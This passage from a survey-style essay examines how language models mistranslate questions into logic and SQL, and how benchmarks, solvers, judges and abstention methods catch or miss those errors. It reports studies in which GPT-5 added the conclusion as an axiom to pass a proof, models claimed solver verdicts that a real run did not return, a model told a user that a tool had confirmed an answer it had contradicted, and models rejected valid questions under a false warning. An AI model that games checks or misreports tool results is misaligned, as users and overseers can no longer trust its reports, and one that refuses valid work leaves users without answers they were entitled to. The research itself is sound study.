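Repair clearly raises the execution rate. The fall in accuracy at three repairs is probably noise, since a third repair can only affect programs that still failed after two, and those were less than 3% of the total. The rise at two repairs is suspect for the same reason. Nearly all the programs ran, but fewer than half of them gave the right answer, and there is no clear sign that error messages made the programs more accurate translations of the questions.

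Accuracy among programs that run also measures faithfulness imperfectly, because these puzzles are multiple-choice and a program that encodes the wrong puzzle will sometimes pick the right option. Checking the translations directly is more informative. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 145 Lean translations from seven systems compiled but failed a faithfulness check, and a later review classified 132 of them as real translation errors. Many were plain mistakes, such as tautologies, the placeholder "True", or premises that could never hold.

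### Invented axioms

A model that writes both the translation and the proof could make its task easier by choosing premises from which the conclusion follows. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this on 303 first-order logic problems. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion in English. The model has to decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain, and support an answer of true or false with a Lean proof.

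In the one-stage design, the model wrote its axioms (formal premises) together with the theorem and the proof. In some runs it could choose its answer freely. In others, Kim and colleagues told it to prove either the conclusion or its negation, and they tested both on every problem. Consistent premises cannot imply both, so two successful proofs meant that the model had changed the premises or that the problem itself was faulty. In further runs, they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

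Between 87% and 99% of the code compiled, and there was little sign of systematic cheating. When the models were free to choose an answer, they were right 94% to 98% of the time when they answered true or false. When told to prove the wrong answer, they mostly reported failure. On one of the two datasets, between 7 and 11 problems per model and condition had proofs of both answers, but most of these problems had contradictory premises or a wrong label in the dataset.

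A language model acting as judge examined 124 wrong answers from the one-stage runs and classified the translation as faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from faithful premises should not lead to a wrong answer, so in those 95 cases either the problem was ambiguous or mislabelled, or the judge missed an error. The judge found unfaithful translations in 34.7% of the wrong answers given with the hint and 16.0% of those given without it, although these are only 17 and 12 cases.

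The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then received them back with an instruction to add a proof and change nothing else. This two-stage design was meant to prevent tampering, but GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts at a proof. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it sometimes mistranslated premises in the first stage, where there was no earlier version to compare them with.

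One problem shows both behaviours. Its premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and its conclusion says that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs the rule that medals won at the place where an event is held are medals won at that event. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not find a proof without that rule, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", apparently because it treated the axiom as illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, and answered "true". The answer key says "true", so an accuracy test would mark DeepSeek-R1 correct and GPT-5 wrong, even though DeepSeek-R1 had altered the premise. Comparing the two stages exposed GPT-5's extra axiom, but the judge missed DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation.

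The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, also missed a case in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six missed errors and some false alarms. The finding that cheating is rare therefore depends partly on a judge that overlooks subtle changes of meaning.

### Strict and charitable readings of a contract

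People who write math problems usually try to state every assumption. Contracts leave much unsaid, so it is less clear what a faithful translation should include. Wang and colleagues tested five models on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. For each pair of clause and claim, the system had to choose entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the clause neither entails nor contradicts the claim. They used the solver's strict definition, under which a clause entails a claim only if the clause cannot be true while the claim is false. Applying this definition to 400 existing examples changed 71 labels from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral.

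The models either judged the English text directly or translated the clause and the claim into logic and judged the formulas themselves. The solver Z3 also evaluated the same formulas separately.

| Model | Model judges the English | Model judges the formulas | Z3 judges the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
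| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Every model scored higher than Z3 on the formulas. Part of the difference comes from code that never ran or failed a basic check. Such code made up 23.6% of DeepSeek's total, and excluding it would raise Z3's score from 45.3% to about 59%. Claude's figures need some caution because the misclassifications listed for Z3 add up to 12%, while the stated error rate is 25.5%.

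In most of the remaining errors, Z3 returned "neutral" although the clause did settle the matter. If a translation leaves out a connecting fact, Z3 cannot supply it. A model that reads the same formulas can recognise the names in them and fill the gap from its own knowledge, which is often correct. But the models were told to reach their verdict by running the solver, and they frequently reported "entailment" or "contradiction" where a real run returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when invalid programs are excluded.

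There is a good case for the charitable reading. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded", and the claim to be checked is that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally. Under a strict reading, the label is "neutral", because the clause doesn't list speech as a way of disclosing information. Few lawyers would hesitate to count it as one, and a system that returned "neutral" for every such claim would be of little use to them.

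Another clause shows why strictness can matter. It allows the recipient to use information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The claim to be checked is that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. If the parties agreed on the purpose in conversation without writing it down, the clause allows a use that the claim forbids, so the claim does not follow from the clause. A model that adds the assumption that the purpose is in the agreement, without stating it, hides the point a lawyer would need to check.

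Z3's "neutral" is the more trustworthy verdict about what the wording establishes, provided that the translation is complete. Otherwise it may only reflect a missing fact, and a reader can't tell which from the verdict alone. Z3 also returned "entailment" for some neutral cases. With Qwen's translations, these errors made up 12.6% of all examples, and some translations contained obligations that appear nowhere in the contract. The model's own verdict may be the better guess, but it should not be presented to the user as the result of a formal proof.

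Wang and colleagues propose having the solver compute the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a neutral verdict, then having a lawyer accept or reject them. For the clauses above, the lawyer would see "speech is a way of disclosing information" and "the agreement states the purpose". The lawyer could accept the first quickly but would need to check the contract for the second. This seems better than choosing one reading for every case, though they have not yet tested it.

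### Translating there and back

One way to check a translation without a reference is to translate it back. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model translate a legal rule into logic, describe the formula in English, and translate that description back into logic. Each step was a separate call with no memory of the others. Z3 then compared the first and last formulas by searching for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

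The study used 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from the state's wildlife code. At first, between 44.7% and 67.1% passed, depending on the model and the subject. When a rule failed, a model identified the first step that had gone wrong, and the system redid the work from there, up to three times. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, this raised the pass rate to 85.3% for traffic and 85.7% for wildlife. GPT-5.2 was poor at diagnosing its own failures and nearly always attributed them to the first translation. When GPT-5.2 translated and Claude diagnosed the failures, the pass rates were 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

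Two translations can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a rule says that a driver may pass on the right if the road is wide enough and the pass is safe, and the first translation omits the safety condition. An English description of that translation will mention only the width of the road. A second translation, made from the description without access to the original rule, will therefore match the first.

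If the last two steps are perfect, the formulas will always match, however bad the first translation is. The test measures those two steps directly. It gives only indirect evidence about the first translation, in that rules that are hard to translate once are probably hard to translate again.

In a small check that fits this analysis, one of the paper's authors compared 25 rules with their first translations without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor flaw. Of the 11 that failed, eight were faithful and three had minor flaws. In this small sample, passing was a fairly good sign of a faithful translation, but most failures did not reflect an error in the first translation.

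Amrollahi and colleagues also used a separate, smaller language model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. Across all their repair methods, it classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that did not. There is little sign that repeated repair helped unfaithful translations pass. When each model diagnosed its own failures, repair raised the number of passes from 258 to 378, summed over both models and both subjects, while the share of passing rules flagged as unrelated or contradictory stayed at about 15%. The smaller model is unreliable on legal text, so these figures are only a rough guide.

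### Sampling several translations

Ni and colleagues also tested filtering their system's sampled programs before the vote. GPT-4 wrote 20 programs for each law-school puzzle, and a majority vote over all the programs that ran solved 45.1% of the puzzles. Filtering out programs that allowed no answer or several raised this to 78.4%.

The improvement is large, but it depends on every exam question having exactly one right option. A program that leaves four options open must therefore be wrong. Someone who asks which suppliers meet a set of conditions can't reject a program this way, because the true answer may be none of them or four. On three other sets of logic problems, where accuracy was already near 100%, discarding programs made almost no difference.

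Some errors also survive the filter. Of 51 puzzles that GPT-4 failed, the filter removed every program for 19, so the system gave no answer. For another 16, all the surviving programs were wrong, and for the other 16, wrong programs outvoted a right one. The system therefore gave a wrong answer without warning on 32 of 230 puzzles, or about 14%.

Voting works best when errors are independent, but the errors in translations by the same model usually are not. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies repeated attempts at mathematics problems, treats N attempts with an average error correlation of ρ as equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes, 20 count as 3.0, and an unlimited number would count as only 3.3, so extra samples soon add very little.

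*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often two wrong formal specifications for the same short program have the same wrong meaning. On one benchmark, this happened 25.2% of the time when both were written in the same formal language and 21.9% of the time when they were written in different ones. On a second benchmark, using different languages lowered the rate from 10.1% to 5.7%. Changing the language evidently helps, but many mistakes come from how the model understood the English, and those can carry over into any language.

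A vote can also fail because no candidate is good enough. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) examined 152 statements for which a model's translations disagreed. By the paper's own test, a majority vote chose a sufficiently strong translation for 116 of them. For 10 statements, an audit found no such translation among the candidates, so no selection method could have succeeded.

### Checks that do not rely on the model

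Clark and Katz avoid shared errors by using a hand-written grammar to produce the reference. Their system, FOL-Proof, parses the English sentence and derives every reading that the grammar allows, including both readings of "Every student read a book". It accepts the model's formula if a solver shows that the formula is equivalent to one of these readings, rejects it only after a complete search finds no match, and otherwise abstains. When FOL-Proof screened translations for a logic solver, the solver was right on every problem that the system answered.

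This result covers only the questions on which the system did not abstain, and most of the benchmarks use short, regular sentences. The clauses that Wang and colleagues studied are much longer and more complicated, and a grammar cannot supply an assumption that the contract never states. The derived readings also help models repair rejected translations. Models fixed 4.8% of these translations without specific feedback, 22.8% with a report of the problem, and 62.6% when shown the closest reading that the grammar allowed.

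The user is another independent source, and the only one who knows the intended meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a test of translation into temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. The system translated correctly 44.4% of the time on its own and 86.1% of the time when it could resolve ambiguities with the user.

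## Database queries that run but answer a different question

To answer a question about stored data, a language model receives the database's schema, which lists the tables and their columns, and writes a command in SQL. The command specifies which tables to read, how to match their rows, which rows to keep, how to group them, and what to count, add or average. As with translation into logic, the engine will reject a command that names a missing column, but it will run a valid command that computes something the user didn't ask for.

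Suppose a shop has one order for 100 and another for 50. It shipped the first in two parcels and the second in one. A manager asks for the total value of the orders that have shipped. Only the parcels table records shipping, so the model joins the two tables on the order number and adds up the amounts. The join produces one row for every matching pair of order and parcel:

| Order | Amount | Parcel |
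|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A |
| 1 | 100 | B |
| 2 | 50 | C |

The engine returns 250 instead of 150, with no error message. A faithful query would select the orders that have at least one parcel and add each order's amount once. Adding only distinct amounts also returns 150 here, but if both orders had cost 100, it would return 100 instead of 200.

Database specialists call this mistake a fan trap. *Grain Theory* (2026) defines it by what one row stands for. A row in the orders table stands for an order, but a row in the joined table stands for a parcel, so any total of order amounts may count some orders more than once. A program can detect the trap from the schema alone, and totaling each table to the required level before joining avoids it. In a similar case from *Time to Move on* (2026), Jane places one $1,000 order for a laptop and a phone, and the query reports that she spent $2,000.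 The error grows when a query joins two tables that each have several rows per customer. In an example from *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026), a customer with three order lines and four shipments produces twelve rows, so the totals count the revenue four times and the units three times.

Better information about the schema does little to prevent these errors. The system in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) checks the model's commands against the live schema. By the paper's estimate, this removed 98.7% of the failures caused by invented schema details. Another 174 queries ran but returned the wrong result. An estimated 60–70% of these grouped or totalled the data at the wrong level, and the rest had faulty joins or filters.

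### Execution accuracy

Researchers usually score these systems by execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as a human-written reference query on a test database. Comparing results is fairer than comparing query text, because many different queries can answer the same question correctly. But two queries with different meanings can return the same result on one database, and the reference query may be wrong.

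If every order in the test database had shipped in a single parcel, the faulty parcel query would return the right total and score as correct. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that omits the condition "salary above 50,000", which passes if every relevant employee in the test data earns more than that. It also notes the opposite error, in which a correct query fails because its output differs in a way that doesn't matter to the user, such as row order.

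Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, replaced the fixed test database with a search for one on which the two queries give different results. Their tool treats the contents of a small database as unknowns, writes both queries as constraints on them, and uses a logic solver to find values that make the results differ. For example, a table whose only id is 2 separates a query for ids above 1 from a query for ids above 2. For the parcel query, one order with two parcels would be enough. When this test was applied to ten systems on BIRD, a widely used benchmark, their measured accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2%.

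Often, however, the reference query was wrong. One question asks for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database marks normal levels as "-" or "+-", and the reference query is meant to exclude both with the condition "level is not '-' or '+-'". SQL treats the second half as a separate condition that is always false, so the query excludes only patients marked "-". All ten systems wrote queries that differ in meaning from this reference. On the test database, the faulty reference and a correct query happened to return the same birthday.

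Other questions are ambiguous. A question about how many male patients underwent testing could call for a count of patients or a count of examinations. The reference query counted one and a model's query counted the other, and both returned 2.

Reference errors may be very common. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found annotation errors in 52.8% of one BIRD test set and 62.8% of a version of Spider, another standard benchmark. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that real users' questions come with no reference query, so a company can't measure execution accuracy on them without paying people to write references.

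A company could instead use a verifier, a model that judges a query without a reference. *TraceSQL* (2026) ran two verifiers on 1,534 of BIRD's reference queries, and they accepted 60.2% and 62.8%. If all the references were correct, both verifiers would have wrongly rejected more than a third of them. Many references are probably wrong, so some of the rejections may be justified, but the test can't show how many.

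### How conformal abstention works

A system that can't reliably recognise a wrong query might still decline to answer when it is unsure. Conformal abstention is a statistical method for deciding how sure the system must be before it answers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this method in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*.

The model writes 50 queries for the same question. The system runs them and groups those that return the same result. It takes its answer from the largest group and uses that group's share of the queries as its confidence score. If the largest group contains 30 of 50 usable queries, the score is 0.6.

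The system then needs a threshold below which it will abstain. To set one, its designers take a calibration set of n questions for which they already know whether the system's answer is right. For each possible threshold, they count the wrong answers the system would give if it answered only the questions that score at least that high. They choose the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

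where α is the risk they are willing to accept. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next question will go wrong. With 254 calibration questions and α = 10%, the threshold may let through at most 24 wrong answers, since 25/255 is just under 10% and 26/255 is just over. If no threshold meets the condition, the system abstains on everything.

If new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, the average chance that the system answers a new question wrongly is at most α. This average includes questions on which the system abstains, so a system that answers only half of the questions could meet a 10% limit even if 20% of its answers are wrong.

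The method also depends on labels marking which calibration answers are right. Designers usually get these labels by comparing each answer with a reference query on the single database that comes with the benchmark. The guarantee therefore covers disagreement with that reference on that database, which is not quite the same as giving the user a wrong answer.

### How the labels change the reported risk

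To measure the difference, Liu and colleagues used the 508 questions of Spider-Realistic, a reworded part of Spider covering 19 databases. They tested four models specialised in SQL, sampled 50 queries per question in three separate runs, and repeatedly split the questions at random into halves for calibration and testing. They compared two sources of labels, which they call oracles. One was the single database that the benchmark supplies for each schema. The other was a test suite with many versions of each database, 670 in all, and an answer had to match the reference on every version.

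With α set to 10% and labels from the single database, the systems appeared to stay within the limit, with a measured risk of 9.5% to 10.0% on the test questions. When Liu and colleagues scored the same answers with the test suite, the risk was between 13% and 20%. They had registered this comparison in advance, and the risk was higher with the test suite for every model and every run. Five other confidence scores did no better, including two that use no query results, only the probabilities the model assigned to its own text.

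The larger figure would be the true risk if every answer that failed the suite were wrong. To find out, Liu and colleagues had an AI reviewer label all 742 distinct cases in which an answer failed. The reviewer blamed the model's query in 288 cases, the reference query in 213, and an underspecified question in 184. In most of the others, the test suite contained data that no real database would hold. The 288 errors in the models' queries were of these types:

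| Error | What the query does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter | Keeps the wrong rows | 129 |
| Wrong join | Matches rows across tables incorrectly | 44 |
| Wrong aggregate | Computes the wrong count, sum, average or extreme | 31 |
| Wrong grouping | Totals the data by the wrong unit | 30 |
| Wrong set operation | Combines or subtracts lists incorrectly | 26 |
| Wrong ordering or limit | Sorts or cuts off the list incorrectly | 19 |
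| Wrong projection | Returns the wrong columns | 9 |

Filters account for 45% of these errors, compared with an estimated 15–20% in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, so the most common error varies with the system and the questions. Wrong groupings are especially easy to miss. Among the 65 errors that had passed on the single database, 24 were wrong groupings and 24 were wrong filters. A typical mistake was to group people by name instead of by a unique key, which gives a wrong result only when two people share a name.

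The suspected faults in the reference queries were often simple. One query looks for a student named "timmothy ward" in a database that stores "Timmothy Ward", so it returns nothing. Another should find the most fuel-efficient car, but the database stores miles per gallon as text, so the query sorts the values alphabetically and returns a Citroën instead of a Mazda. A model that answered either question correctly would be marked wrong.

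Two SQL experts then examined reference queries without seeing the AI reviewer's labels. Of the 73 queries the reviewer had flagged, they judged 40 defective. They found 8 defective queries in a sample of 40 from the 130 unflagged questions with at least one failed answer, and 3 in a sample of 40 from the 305 unflagged questions with no failed answers. Scaling the samples up gives about 40 + 26 + 23 = 89 defective references among the 508 questions, or 17.5%, with an uncertainty interval of 12.2% to 22.8%. The experts worked in the same laboratory as the researchers and had seen examples of the kinds of defect the AI reviewer reported, which may have influenced their judgments.

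For a direct estimate of the risk to users, two other experts judged the answers themselves. They covered every distinct answer that two of the models gave in one run, 1,028 in all, without seeing the reference query or either set of labels. The table shows the risk of the same abstention rule, calibrated to 10% on the single database, under each set of labels:

| Model | Single database | Test suite | Experts |
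|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

The stricter test was too lenient for one model and too harsh for the other. The experts judged only about 37% of the answers that failed it to be wrong, so it rejected many good answers. But they also judged 17.7% of XiYan's passing answers to be wrong. Because far more answers passed than failed, these make up about 72 of the 93 XiYan answers that both experts called wrong. More test databases would probably not have caught most of them, since a query that makes the same mistake as a faulty reference query will return the same result on any data.

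Calibrating on the test suite lowered the risk, as judged by experts, by 2.4 points for XiYan and 4.6 for Kwai. Almost all of the reduction came from changing which questions the systems answered, since they chose the same query 97.1% of the time. Three of the four models answered about 14 to 17 percentage points fewer questions.

The labels also affect which confidence score looks best. Liu and colleagues built two versions of each agreement-based score, grouping queries by their results on either the single database or the suite. For all four models, every score separated right answers from wrong ones better when the labels came from the same databases as the groups. With labels from the suite, the suite-based score led by 8.3 points for XiYan and 9.2 for Kwai, measured by how often a right answer scores above a wrong one. With the experts' labels, the lead was 7.0 points for Kwai but only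 1.5 for XiYan, which could be chance.

These results come from one benchmark and two related families of models, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. The dependence on labels should still apply, because the threshold formula relies only on the labels to determine what counts as wrong.

### Questions with a false or missing premise

A flawed question may be impossible to translate faithfully into a query. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the "person with id 5" when the database has no table of persons. A model may interpret "person" as "actor" and write a query that runs without error. The user then receives a fact about an actor, with no sign that the model made this choice.

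PremiseSQL contains 1,800 flawed questions, each paired with the original question from which GPT-5.1 produced it. The flaws include ambiguous wording, contradictory conditions, missing information, and requests that SQL or the database cannot fulfil. Another model and then human reviewers checked most of them. Lin and colleagues gave 16 models the flawed and original questions under three instructions:

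| Instruction to the model | Flaws detected | Originals for which it wrote SQL | Originals it judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write SQL for the question | 31.9% | 98.8% | Not asked |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% | 82.6% |
| The question contains a flaw | 93.1% | 52.3% | 32.1% |

Without a warning, even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected fewer than half of the flaws. The last instruction is false for the original questions, but many models acted on it anyway. Under this instruction, the largest Qwen3.5 model detected 96.8% of the flaws but wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled far less often and wrote SQL for 94.1% of the originals. A high detection rate therefore means little unless we also know how many good questions the model rejects.

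Warning the models that a question may contain errors helped mostly with obvious flaws. With the warning, they detected more than 90% of contradictions, but only 24% of ambiguous questions and 19% of questions with unclear intent. Lin and colleagues analysed 8,000 failures and found that the model had added an unsupported assumption in 72.6% of them, as in the actor example.

Some of the rejections of original questions may have been reasonable, because the originals come from Spider and BIRD, which contain ambiguous questions. The first expert audit by Liu and colleagues found the question underspecified in 7 of the 40 sampled cases where no model's answer had failed the suite. A model that questions the wording of such an item loses a point in PremiseSQL, though a real user might welcome the request for clarity.

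### Longer analyses over several databases

Business questions often require more than one query. Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies building AI agents for data analysis, and designed the Data Agent Benchmark around the difficulties the companies described. It has 104 questions on 17 datasets, and each question draws on at least two databases. The same book may have the identifier "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another, and a publication date may appear only inside a sentence. The agent can run database commands and Python programs as often as it needs.

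Of three agents, the one using GPT-5.5 did best and was right in 57% of its attempts. The agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right in 52% and 48%. With five attempts per question, the best agent found the right answer at least once for only 70% of the questions. The scoring was generous, since a response passed if it contained the right answer, even alongside incorrect statements.

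Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify a sample of the failures. Where an agent had completed its work but answered wrongly, 57% of the errors were in carrying out the computation, 31% in the plan and 11% in the choice of data. Two of the wrong answers came from agents that had found the right data and whose programs all ran. One agent planned to average the books' average ratings when the question called for the average of all reviews, which gives a book with two reviews as much weight as a book with two thousand. The other carried out its plan with a search pattern for "MALE" that also matched "FEMALE", so it assigned patients the wrong sex.

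The exact share of errors from each cause is uncertain. A human reviewer fully agreed with GPT-5's classification in only 20 of 30 cases, and a second model, GPT-5.4, attributed 44% of the errors to the computation and 42% to the plan. But both models attributed only 11% to 13% of the errors to the choice of data, so checking that the agent used the right tables would miss most of them.

In the main test, the agents received hints about data problems such as mismatched identifiers, and these hints had mixed effects. On one dataset of government contracts, two of the agents made far fewer tool calls without the hints, missed a corrupted identifier column, and returned wrong answers. On another dataset, a hint that didn't apply to the question led an agent to replace its correct first answer with a wrong one. Averaged over all the datasets, removing the hints changed accuracy by no more than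 four percentage points.

### Warning signs from the database

The database can provide evidence that a query is wrong. Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *SQLENS*, describe a query that should count the women who opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. It searches for "jesenik" and "Female", but the database stores "Jesenik" and "F", so no rows match and the query returns 0 instead of 26. A condition that matches no rows is one of the warning signs their system, SQLens, looks for.

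Correcting the two words changes the result to 23, which looks plausible but is still wrong because the query also matches client numbers to account numbers, which identify different things. SQLens can still flag the query, because the query includes the accounts table when the database allows a direct link between clients and districts.

SQLens combines nine signals of this kind with several from a language model. It estimates how reliable each signal is from how the signals agree with one another, without training on correct answers. Gong and colleagues tested it on BIRD with queries from four systems, all built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. When asked whether its own query was right, the model flagged 8% to 43% of the wrong queries, depending on the system, while SQLens flagged 45% to 76%.

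Many of SQLens's alarms were false. Of the queries it flagged from CHESS, the most accurate of the four systems, only 53% were wrong. Signals based on abnormal results were right at least 98% of the time, but for two of the three systems in that comparison they caught less than 14% of the errors. These figures all use BIRD's reference queries as the standard, so some of the "false" alarms may have been correct.

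False alarms matter because trying to repair a good query can break it. When the model reviewed, without any signals, queries generated from a basic prompt, it fixed 22 and broke 21. With SQLens, it fixed 66 and broke 16. Gong and colleagues had it repair one problem at a time. When they presented all the signals at once, it fixed only 47 and broke 17.

A newer check compares two translations of the same question. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) has a model write one query for speed and another for readability, then tries to prove in Lean that both return the same rows on every possible database. Such a proof rules out the possibility that the queries agree only by coincidence on a single test database. If the proof fails, the system searches for a small database on which the queries differ, which would prove that at least one of them is wrong.

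Gadgil and colleagues argue that two wrong translations are unlikely to be wrong in exactly the same way. This seems optimistic when both come from the same model, since these often share errors. Their method also treats a query's result as a set, so it can't distinguish two queries whose results differ only in how often a row appears.

### Compiling queries from approved definitions

Another approach is to stop the model from writing SQL at all. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes a system in which people first write a file of approved business definitions. For an insurance company, the file defines terms such as "total loss" and distinguishes the policyholder from the agent who sold the policy. It also states which links between tables can multiply rows.

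The model reads the question and chooses from the definitions and links that apply to it, but it cannot name a table or write a join. An ordinary program then compiles those choices into SQL. When a link could multiply rows, the program totals each quantity separately before joining, as the parcel query required. If it has no safe way to do this, it rejects the request.

Ai compared this system with one that writes SQL directly from the schema. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna and answered 38 insurance questions three times each, for 114 runs per system:

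| Outcome | Direct SQL | Compiled SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78 | 113 |
| Refused | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong but executed | 29 | 0 |
| Matched on this data, but query suspect | 7 | 0 |

In the separate counts, the direct system never refused, so its users would have had no warning in any of the 29 wrong runs. The suspect runs are those whose result matched the reference but whose query a judging model predicted would fail on other data. Ai also shows how such a query can pass. A faulty join returns the correct count of 2 on the original database, but returns 3 after a row is added that should not change the count.

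The comparison favours the compiled system in several ways. The compiled system had the approved definitions, which the direct system never saw, and could retry once after a refusal. Ai developed the compiler while examining these same questions, and excluded six others after seeing the systems' outputs. Across all 44 questions, including those six, the compiled system was right in all three runs on 38 and the direct system on 22, so the exclusions don't explain the difference. But the experiment cannot separate the benefit of compiling from the benefit of better information, and it covers only one company's data.

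The compiler also can't check whether the model chose the definition the user had in mind. If the file defines both gross and net premiums and the user asks only for "premiums", either choice will compile into valid SQL. And if the file doesn't cover a question, the system has to refuse even when the database contains the answer. Ai therefore recommends this design for companies that repeatedly ask the same kinds of complicated question and for which a plausible wrong answer would be costly. For occasional questions about a simple database, writing the definitions may cost more than the errors they prevent.

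## Misreading or setting aside a correct result

A model can write a faithful query, receive the right result, and still give the user a wrong answer. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked for the smallest squared distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model wrote a program that returned the correct value, 17, but its own reasoning led to 18, and it answered 18.

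The program was right. Every point on the curve satisfies x² = 2y + 18, so its squared distance from the origin is

x² + y² = y² + 2y + 18 = (y + 1)² + 17.

The squared term cannot be negative, so the smallest value is 17, at y = −1 and x = ±4. The model could have found its mistake by trying the point (4, −1), whose squared distance is 16 + 1 = 17, which is less than 18.

### How often models ignore a correct output

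Xu and colleagues studied open-weight models trained to combine written reasoning with Python programs. They had another language model check more than 32,000 solutions for contradictions between the reasoning and the program's output. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained such a contradiction, and in more than half of these cases the model that wrote the solution kept its own conclusion.

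Some answers were wrong even though the program had returned the correct result. These cases made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four datasets. For a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, 15% of the errors would be 6% of all questions.

This count probably includes more than outright rejections. The auditing model judged whether the program's output was correct, not why the final answer differed from it, so some models may have misread the result or copied it wrongly. The standard prompt for two of the models in the study also described the interpreter's output as "only auxiliary" and left them free to disbelieve it, which gave them little reason to defer to it.

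### A confidence threshold for outputs

Xu and colleagues' remedy uses the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. For each piece of the program, the system takes the highest probability the model gave to any candidate. It then combines these n values into one score by taking their geometric mean, the nth root of their product.

If the score is at least 0.96, the system inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that the code is trustworthy and the model should believe the result. If the score is lower, the system inserts an instruction to improve the code or reconsider the reasoning. The method requires no retraining.

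The method raised the average accuracy of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems by between 4.1 and 7.5 percentage points. Any threshold from 0.93 to 0.98 worked about equally well. Accuracy fell with a much lower threshold, where the models accepted almost every output, and with a much higher one, where they ignored the tool. The gain seems to come from distinguishing good programs from bad ones, since simply telling the models to trust the tool more did worse.

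The gains were uneven, however. The four models with 7 billion parameters improved by 10 to 17 points on the Minerva dataset, but by less than 3 points on a set of olympiad problems. All eight models were open and fairly small (4 to 32 billion parameters), so the gains may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

The score can also hide a doubtful piece in a long program. If a model gives one piece a probability of 0.4 and every other piece 0.99, a 20-piece program scores 0.946, and the system prompts the model to reconsider. A 100-piece program scores 0.981, and the system prompts the model to accept the result, although the doubtful piece may be just as important. A model that misinterprets the question can also write the wrong program with high confidence throughout.

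### When the model already has an answer

Larger models set results aside too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a test environment in which a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

Anthropic's researchers traced which of the model's internal signals had produced this number. The model had already computed 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and that answer outweighed the tool's 492. The researchers concluded that the model had not substituted 491 to deceive. But signals associated with deception and error became active just afterwards, which suggests that the model then detected the mismatch.

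An accuracy test would count this answer as correct, but the user would believe that the tool had confirmed the number when the tool had contradicted it. The same mechanism could make the model reject a correct output if its earlier answer were wrong. This may have happened with 17 and 18, though Xu and colleagues did not examine the model's internal signals.

Whether a model should prefer its own answer depends on how well it uses tools. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, put the same questions to models twice, once allowing only memory and once only tools. The table shows how often the two answers differed and which one was right, as a share of all questions:

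| Model | Answers differed | Only the tool-based answer was right | Only the model's own answer was right | Both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2% | 1.2% | 38.1% | 44.0% |

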